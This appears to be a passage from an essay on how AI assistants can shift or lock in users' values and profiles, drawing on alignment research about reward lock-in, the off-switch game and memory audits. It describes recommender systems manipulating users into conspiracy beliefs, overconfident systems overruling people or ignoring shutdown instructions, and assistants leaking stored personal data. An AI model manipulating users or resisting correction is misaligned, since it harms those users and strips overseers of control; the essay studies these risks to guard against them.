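Another option is to score everything by the values the person had at the start. This protects Bob if he starts using the system before he believes in conspiracies. If he starts afterwards, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to stop believing them, it will act to restore the belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his values again every few months might not help, because he would repeat the preferences that the system had maintained.

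Lock-in can also block changes that a person would welcome. Suppose that Mara at 24 scores a weekend away at 10 and a weekend at home at 2. After she has a baby, a month of weekends at home would lead her to score a weekend away at 3 and one at home at 9, and she would be glad to have changed. But an assistant that serves her original values keeps suggesting trips, because it gives no weight to the judgement she would make after that month.

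Serving the original values doesn't always preserve them, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it and score each step at −10. A system that serves his original ambition will still push him into poetry and keep him there.

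### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count:

| Notion | Whose values count | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Any change that enough later satisfaction makes up for | It converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any change that the person ends up approving of | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
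| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Anything the original person would favour | It locks in old values and keeps Derek writing poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Serving changes that would have happened anyway | It gives up on helping people develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Help that leaves the person's state of mind on its natural course | It often allows only inaction |
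| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Whatever the person wants next | It chooses clickbait, and keeps Bob converted if he already is |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged to be correct, such as idealised values | Anything that scores well by that set | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of the person that could result | Only plans that every version considers at least as good as inaction | It often allows only inaction |

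The last approach combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". The system first discards any plan that some version of the person considers worse than inaction. It then chooses a plan that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

### Whether every notion fails

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples prove that each notion can fail, but don't show how often it would.

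ParetoUD is the best candidate for an exception. In five of their cases, the researchers never judged its behaviour undesirable, though they found one hard to assess. It also doesn't always choose inaction. They describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, when every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck would be worst. The same could be true of Mara if both job offers are about to lapse:

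| Who is judging | Do nothing | Encourage the far job | Encourage the near job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara while undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mara after taking the far job | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Mara after taking the near job | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Both kinds of encouragement satisfy the rule, because every version of Mara prefers them to doing nothing. But the rule doesn't determine which to choose. The assistant could toss a coin to decide which version of herself Mara becomes, and she would approve of the result either way.

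ParetoUD is also stricter than it first appears, because it gives a veto to every version of Mara that the system could produce, including those it could produce only by manipulating her. Suppose the assistant could make her believe that pensions are a fraud. That version of Mara would object to advice about saving, so the rule would forbid the advice even if the assistant never misled her. The more ways a system has to change people, the less the rule allows it to do to help them. Ignoring the manipulated versions would solve this, but someone would have to define manipulation.

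Some of the excessive caution arises because the model puts a person's beliefs and values together in one state of mind, so telling Mara the true rents in the far city could count as changing her reward function. Constrained real-time reward would then forbid the assistant to tell her. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in beliefs alone generally shouldn't count as a change in reward. A model that kept beliefs separate from values would allow more useful help, though its designers would still have to decide which changes in belief are acceptable.

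Their strongest argument for the conclusion doesn't depend on these details. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it nudges her, she becomes energetic and wants to be nudged, even on future evenings when she will be tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so a rule based only on the scores can't let the trainer nudge Diana while stopping the recommender from converting Bob.

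If the two cases should have different answers, no rule based only on these scores can be right about both. A rule that also uses other facts might be. Diana may have asked for the nudges on Sunday, when she was rested, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. The trainer may give her accurate information about exercise, while the recommender shows him false claims. A developer could add such facts to the model, but would then have to decide which of them matter.

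### Past, present and future selves

Parfit used cases like Derek's to ask whether a desire that someone no longer has can still give them a reason to act. He pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If Mara wants to swim this evening, she probably wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. Her wish never to lose touch with her brother is not conditional in this way. An assistant should drop the first kind of desire when she changes her mind. It is harder to decide what the assistant should do about the second kind, because she wanted it to be satisfied even if she later stopped caring.

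Parfit noticed that if future desires count because the timing of a desire makes no difference, then past desires count too, and we can't ignore them just because we can only affect the future. Yet few people think that an adult should write poetry to satisfy an ambition he had as a boy. The alternative is to act on one's present aims. Carroll and colleagues consider this broadly equivalent to the initial-reward notion, so an assistant that adopted it could lock in those aims.

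They describe a case that tests these views. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If only her present aims count, the assistant should order it. But she meant her first request to apply precisely when she no longer agreed with it, so it deserves more weight than an ordinary past preference. The assistant could reasonably ask what has changed. New medical advice would be a better reason to drop the rule than a bad day at work.

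Richard Pettigrew, who thinks that people facing transformative experiences can assign probabilities to their future values, proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He recommends a weighted average of how a person's different selves would score each option:

$$V(\text{option}) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(\text{option})$$

Here $u_i$ is the score from self $i$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight. Suppose Mara now scores moving to the far city at 4 and staying at 8. If she moves, her later self will score the move at 9, and if she stays, her later self will score staying at 7. With equal weights, moving scores 6.5 and staying 7.5. If her present self has a weight of only 0.2, because she will live with the result for decades, moving scores 8.0 and staying 7.2. Moving scores higher than staying when her present self's weight is below one third.

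Carroll and colleagues consider this approach a significant step forward but raise two problems. If Mara reassesses the weights at each new decision, she may start plans that she later abandons. Her present scores may also already reflect how much she cares about her future self, so weighting that self separately could count the same concern twice. Averaging also doesn't prevent manipulation. If an assistant could make Mara's later self score the move at 12 instead of 9, moving would become the better option even with equal weights, at 8.0 against 7.5.

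Some philosophers therefore judge a change by the process that produced it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have if they had paid attention to the process. This holds only if nothing impaired their ability to reflect and they aren't deceiving themselves.

This distinguishes cases with identical scores. If the original Bob saw that a recommender was converting him because believers click more, he would surely resist. Diana might not resist if she saw that the trainer was reminding her of a goal she had set herself. But the converted Bob may look back at the process and approve of it. The account then depends on showing that the conspiracy theories have impaired his ability to reflect, which he would deny. Somebody else has to judge whether he is reasoning well, and process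 accounts might have seemed to avoid that kind of judgement.

### What would make influence legitimate

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge, which steers people towards a choice without forcing it, is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could create that approval, and suggests that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea to long plans and to every version of a person.

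Agreement both before and after a change is good evidence that the change is legitimate, but it shouldn't be a strict requirement. Some people resist a change and are later right to be grateful for it, as sometimes happens in therapy. Agreement beforehand also depends on when somebody asks. Diana may say yes on Sunday but no on Tuesday, when she's tired.

A better approach is to ask people in advance what kinds of influence they accept, rather than to approve a particular result. Mara could tell the assistant to challenge her whenever she turns something down because it scares her. Like a student who takes a class to learn to love music, she doesn't know what she will come to value as a result. The influence would be legitimate if the assistant's claims were true and reasonably complete, and if she could see what it was doing and tell it to stop. The assistant would also have to offer the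 same challenge when doing so would probably lead her to use it less. That last condition excludes the incentive in Bob's case, where the system gains by making him easier to please.

There are reasons to ask more of an assistant than we ask of anyone else. Mara's parents, friends and colleagues have also shaped her values without permission, and often without noticing, but they influence her in different directions, and she generally knows who they are and what they want. A popular assistant influences millions of people at once, and a small influence can matter more when it reaches almost everyone and nothing counteracts it. The three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested came from different companies, yet they moved people's values in nearly the same direction on Schwartz's circle.

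Consent may also be too easy to obtain. Many of the users Sharma and colleagues describe had asked for moral verdicts and seemed content to accept them. The researchers worry about deference when it leads to judgements that don't reflect the person's own values. They don't consider it harmful in itself, since people can reasonably defer to a doctor or a parent. Asking for a verdict therefore doesn't by itself make the resulting influence legitimate. If Mara asks whether it would be selfish to leave, the assistant can ask what she thinks she owes her parents before offering an opinion. This takes her request seriously without replacing her judgement, though it would become irritating if the assistant never answered a direct question.

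A more basic objection is that requiring permission makes no sense because an assistant can't avoid influencing people. It has to mention one consideration before the others, and the chatbots in the experiment shifted people's priorities without recommending anything. Even "doing nothing" is hard to define when Mara already uses the assistant every day, because withdrawing it would affect her too. This is a good argument against requiring neutrality, but the assistant can still ask permission and disclose its influence. If Mara is discussing the far job late in the evening, it can tell her that conversations like this one have made people put more weight on success for a short time, and suggest that she reply to the employer in the morning.

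## How an inaccurate profile becomes fixed, and how it can be kept correctable

An assistant that has Mara's permission to influence her can still be wrong about her. Some errors also keep the assistant from getting the evidence that would correct them.

### Selective evidence

Suppose the assistant suggests plans for Mara's free Saturdays. Option A is a professional event and option B is an outing with her brother. It offers each once. She accepts A, but turns down B because her brother has an exam that week. If the assistant begins with a uniform prior, which treats every acceptance rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimate after $s$ acceptances in $n$ offers is

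$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

This gives 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. The assistant now offers only A, and Mara accepts 50 of the next 100 offers. A's estimate falls to 52/103, or 0.505, while B's stays at 0.33 because the assistant gets no new evidence about B. If she would accept B 60% of the time, the assistant will keep offering her the worse option, and the hundred observations it has collected will seem to support that choice.

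Later refusals of A are unlikely to correct the mistake. If Mara's true acceptance rate for A is 0.5, there is only about a 15% chance that a run of refusals ever brings A's estimate below B's. One in five people with these acceptance rates would have the same unlucky start, accepting the first A and refusing the first B.

The estimate of 0.33 doesn't show how little the assistant knows about B. On the same evidence, there is still about a 25% chance that Mara likes B more than A, which is a good reason to try B again. On the assistant's current estimates, offering B ten more times would lead to an expected 1.7 fewer acceptances than offering A instead. If Mara's true acceptance rate for B is 0.6, she would accept about six of those ten offers, and the estimate for B would rise to 0.54, above the estimate for A.

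The same thing can happen in conversations. An assistant that believes Mara cares mostly about her career will ask about work, so her answers will be about work.

### When the person adopts the profile

Mara might also come to believe a wrong profile. This seems to have happened to the participant in the study by Yun and colleagues who doubted his own answer about national security after reading the model's explanation. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But he had never discussed the subject, so the explanation was based on almost no evidence. He may have accepted it more readily because he felt the model had correctly identified his wish to be rich, which he had played down in the questionnaire.

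Other participants rejected the model's scores when they could see a bad inference. One man rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 for him, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He laughed and called the connection forced. Another participant rejected a high score for wanting power over people, which the model had inferred from his playful questioning of the chatbot. The first man could challenge the remark the model cited, but people have no such evidence to challenge when an explanation is based on what they didn't say.

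These are a few reactions from one set of interviews, and the researchers didn't check whether the first man's doubts lasted. His second answer may have been more accurate, but the explanation gave him no good reason to prefer it.

If a person comes to agree with an inaccurate profile, an assistant that checks the profile against their answers could mistake that agreement for accuracy. Suppose Mara's score for tradition is 5 and her profile says 2. Each time they discuss it, her score moves 20% of the way towards the profile's, and the assistant moves the profile's score 20% of the way towards hers. After five discussions, the gap has shrunk from 3 points to less than a quarter of a point, and both scores are close to 3.5. The profile looks far more accurate, but half of the improvement comes from Mara moving towards the profile's original, mistaken score.

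### How copies of the profile spread

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories. About 52% contained psychological information, such as emotions, desires or beliefs. One memory records that a user fears failure, particularly when making major career decisions.

The researchers found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. The other 16% would average about five per person across the 65 people whose data contained memories. Even a memory that accurately records an old conversation can be out of date.

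Errors spread further when the assistant acts on them. Suppose it assigns a 75% probability (odds of 3 to 1) to Mara putting work before family. It manages her calendar, so it declines some of her brother's invitations, and he invites her less often. A second assistant inherits the profile, reads the calendar and finds few family events. If it treats the calendar as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. A later model trained on both assistants' decisions could count the original guess a third time and reach 96%, even though Mara has supplied no new evidence at any stage. A wrongly inferred age can spread in the same way.

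Some copies leave the system. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether an assistant would disclose stored information while sending emails for a user. It reports a leakage rate of 31.9% for Gemini, and the disclosed details included highly sensitive ones. If an assistant told Mara's employer that she was anxious about her career, correcting her profile afterwards would not change what the employer believed.

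### Fixed profiles and fixed values

In all these cases the profile is fixed, but Mara can still change. Her values could also become fixed. Suppose an assistant shows her little except career opportunities for ten years, and she loses touch with everyone who lives differently. She may come to put achievement first and never encounter a reason to reconsider. Her profile would then be accurate, so asking her about her values would only confirm it.

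Correcting a fixed profile of Mara requires new evidence about her, but if her values themselves have become fixed, she needs new experiences to change them. A fixed profile and fixed values can also reinforce each other. This happens in reward lock-in, where a system that serves a person's original values also keeps those values from changing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

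Values can be stable without being locked in. Someone who has put family first for forty years, through several jobs and a few serious arguments, has had many chances to change. That priority would be locked in only if no such experience could have changed it.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether the beliefs of whole populations could become fixed. They hypothesise that language models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, that people take the repetition as independent confirmation, and that later models then learn the strengthened beliefs.

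Their mathematical model has $N-1$ people and one AI system, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each keeps making noisy measurements of it. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$ relative to its own, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. The researchers prove that everyone's beliefs converge on the truth if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$$

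and that above this threshold they don't. Confidence then grows faster through repetition than through measurement, so random errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Whether this makes lock-in almost inevitable for a popular assistant depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the AI gives each person a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the threshold becomes $\lambda_2 = 1$ for a population of any size, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. For Mara and a personal assistant, $N$ is 2, so the product of the two weights has to exceed 1. An assistant that knew little about her might give her statements twice the weight of its own estimate. Her beliefs about herself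 could become locked in if she gave its view of her more than half the weight of her own.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the group moved from a range of opinions to a narrow and fairly extreme position. However, the researchers specified how much the simulated people should trust the authority and gave them no new facts. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can produce lock-in under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about how often they hold.

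Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real users' conversations from WildChat, a dataset with about 167,000 users of a site that offered access to ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Regressions on the most active users also estimated downward changes after updates on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

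The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. People might use a new version for different tasks, and the variety of subjects in their messages is only a rough guide to the variety of their values. The feedback mechanism is plausible and consistent with the data, but the data don't show that any belief or value has become locked in. The study also didn't follow what happens to one person's profile.

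### Why overconfidence removes the reason to ask

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to accept an invitation for Mara. Doing nothing is worth 0 to her. The assistant's belief about the value of accepting follows a bell curve with a mean of μ, which is positive, and a standard deviation of σ. If it accepts without asking, the expected value is μ. If it lets her veto the plan and she knows what she wants, she gets the benefit when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. The veto therefore adds

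$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \mu\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the veto adds about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it adds about 0.004, because the assistant's estimated chance that the plan is bad is only 2%, compared with 31% in the first case.

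If the time and irritation of answering a question leave Mara 0.05 worse off, the uncertain assistant should ask and the confident one should not. But if the confident assistant is wrong about its accuracy and the true standard deviation is 2, each question it skips leaves her about 0.35 worse off. The assistant also misses the answer that would have revealed the problem. An assistant that assumes her values never drift will eventually reach this state, because every observation makes it more certain.

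Researchers study this kind of deference with assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human switch it off. They prove that the robot never does worse by letting a perfectly rational human decide, and that it does better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

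Real people make mistakes, which changes the result. Here is what the veto adds if Mara follows the exponential choice model with a choice consistency (β) of 1:

| | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mara never makes a mistake | +0.40 | +0.004 |
| Mara's β is 1 | +0.21 | −0.23 |

The confident assistant now expects to do better by overruling her, while the uncertain one should still let her decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

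Overruling someone is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. But an assistant that underestimates Mara's β could treat her like the toddler and dismiss her objections as mistakes.

In their analysis, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, and one with too much is ineffective. The loss from excessive uncertainty gets steeper as the number of available actions grows.

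### Uncertainty about the wrong things

These results assume that the machine gives the truth some probability. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where θ is either 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error makes the system calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

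By the faulty system's estimate, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice, and it ignores even an instruction to shut down. When θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the result is a loss of 50. This adds an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could ever gain.

An assistant could make a similar mistake with Mara. It might be unsure whether she wants the far job for its pay or its status, and ask her about both, without considering that she might not want to leave. It would seem open to correction, but none of her answers could change its recommendation.

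Carey argues that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which no practical system can manage. He suggests relying on a small component that engineers can check thoroughly. In his example, a system programmed to obey every shutdown instruction lets the human achieve an average of 0.9. Even this approach fails if the system can avoid the situations where the instruction works.

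Uncertainty is still useful despite the objection, since a system that is certain and wrong would do no better. But the objection does mean Mara needs some controls that work whatever the assistant believes about her. If she deletes an entry, the assistant should not first decide whether the deletion is consistent with her values.

### What each remedy repairs and costs

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it costs or misses |
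|---|---|---|
| A minimum level of uncertainty | Estimates that barely respond to new evidence | Less precise estimates for people who haven't changed |
| Exploratory questions and offers | Options that the assistant gave up on too early | The person's time, and some poor suggestions |
| Expiry dates | Entries that used to be true | Lasting values may disappear along with old moods |
| Links to evidence | Inferences from silence or trivial remarks | People have to read them, and they can't show what the assistant never asked |
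| User editing | Errors that the person notices | It takes effort, and doesn't help once the person believes the error |
| Separate profiles by context | Errors that spread from work to family life | Less evidence for each profile |
| Keeping options open | Harm from errors that nobody has found yet | Opportunities that require commitment |

A minimum level of uncertainty makes the assistant ask more questions only if the minimum is high enough. In the invitation example, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.85 for a question that carries a penalty of 0.05 to be worth asking. A minimum also can't help if the assistant has left out the possibility that matters, as in Carey's example.

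Exploratory questions require less of Mara than exploratory offers, because she can say she likes seeing her brother without giving up a Saturday. The assistant should ask questions whose answers could change what it does. It should also avoid asking right after a long chat about careers, since chatbot conversations can temporarily shift people's reported values.

Expiry dates would help most if they prompted a question instead of deleting the entry. In HorizonBench, a test of whether models notice changed preferences, Li and colleagues tried something close to deletion by letting models read only the most recent messages. Every model was less accurate than when it could read the full history. A memory tool called Mem0 only matched the accuracy of the full history. A note about Mara's mood could reasonably expire within a week, but a broad value might need checking only every year or two.

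Yun and colleagues recommend linking each inference to the messages behind it, showing how uncertain it is, and giving reasons for and against it, but they did not test these features. The kebab example suggests that the links could work, because people can judge a connection when they see it. The assistant would also have to say when it has no relevant messages.

Letting users state corrections should help, since two newer models did better on HorizonBench when the user stated a changed preference outright. But a correction could still have little effect if the assistant treats it as just another observation.

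Separate profiles suit people who express different values at work and at home. But dividing the same evidence equally among five contexts makes each estimate's margin of error about 2.2 times as wide. The assistant would also need to combine the profiles for decisions that affect several parts of her life, such as moving to the far city.

Keeping options open protects Mara when the other remedies fail. Suppose a flexible lease in the far city costs $600 more than a fixed one, and leaving a fixed lease early costs $3,000. If there is a 30% chance that she will want to come home, the fixed lease has an expected penalty of $900, so the flexible one is better. An overconfident assistant that put the chance at 10% would expect a penalty of $300 and recommend the fixed lease. However, some of the most valuable choices, such as having a child, can't be made flexible. Carroll and colleagues found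 that very cautious rules often permit only inaction, which has its own drawbacks.

If a developer could add only two of these remedies, exploratory questions and user editing would be a good pair. Editing lets Mara correct the errors she can see. Questions can also reveal errors that are hidden from her because the assistant has stopped suggesting something, such as the outings.

### Memory controls in current assistants

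Dash and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI's documentation, users can review, update and delete ChatGPT's memories. ChatGPT can save details that might be useful later without being asked. It isn't supposed to save short-lived facts, and it's supposed to save sensitive information, such as health details, only if the user asks. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) quotes an FAQ from about February 2026 in which OpenAI tells users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

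In practice, users get most of that control after the system has saved something. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of memories, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 updates. Few people would want to approve every entry, but Mara can't correct a memory she doesn't know about. In the study by Dash and colleagues, about 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories, despite the policy.

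Jarin and colleagues tested the controls of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They created accounts for two invented people, disclosed personal details in conversation, and then questioned the assistants about them. The memories that users could see contained about 20% less information than the assistants had stored. Deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants could reveal, but all five still disclosed some of the deleted information.

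The researchers also pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", which could appear in an ordinary email or document. This increased the storage of sensitive details by 25% for Copilot and 15% for Claude. If Mara pasted in a message from her manager that said "remember, the team comes first", an assistant might save it as her own view.

Even an accurate list of memories would leave out much of what Mara needs to know. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that users who can inspect a memory store see its contents at one moment, but not what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. Mara could delete "puts work first" without learning that three years earlier the assistant had stopped suggesting outings with her brother.

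These audits mostly concern privacy, and none measured how long a wrong value estimate persists. A researcher could measure this by planting a known error in a profile, such as a falsely low score for benevolence, and counting how many conversations it takes to disappear with and without each remedy. The test should include people who never open the memory page, since they depend entirely on the assistant to detect errors.
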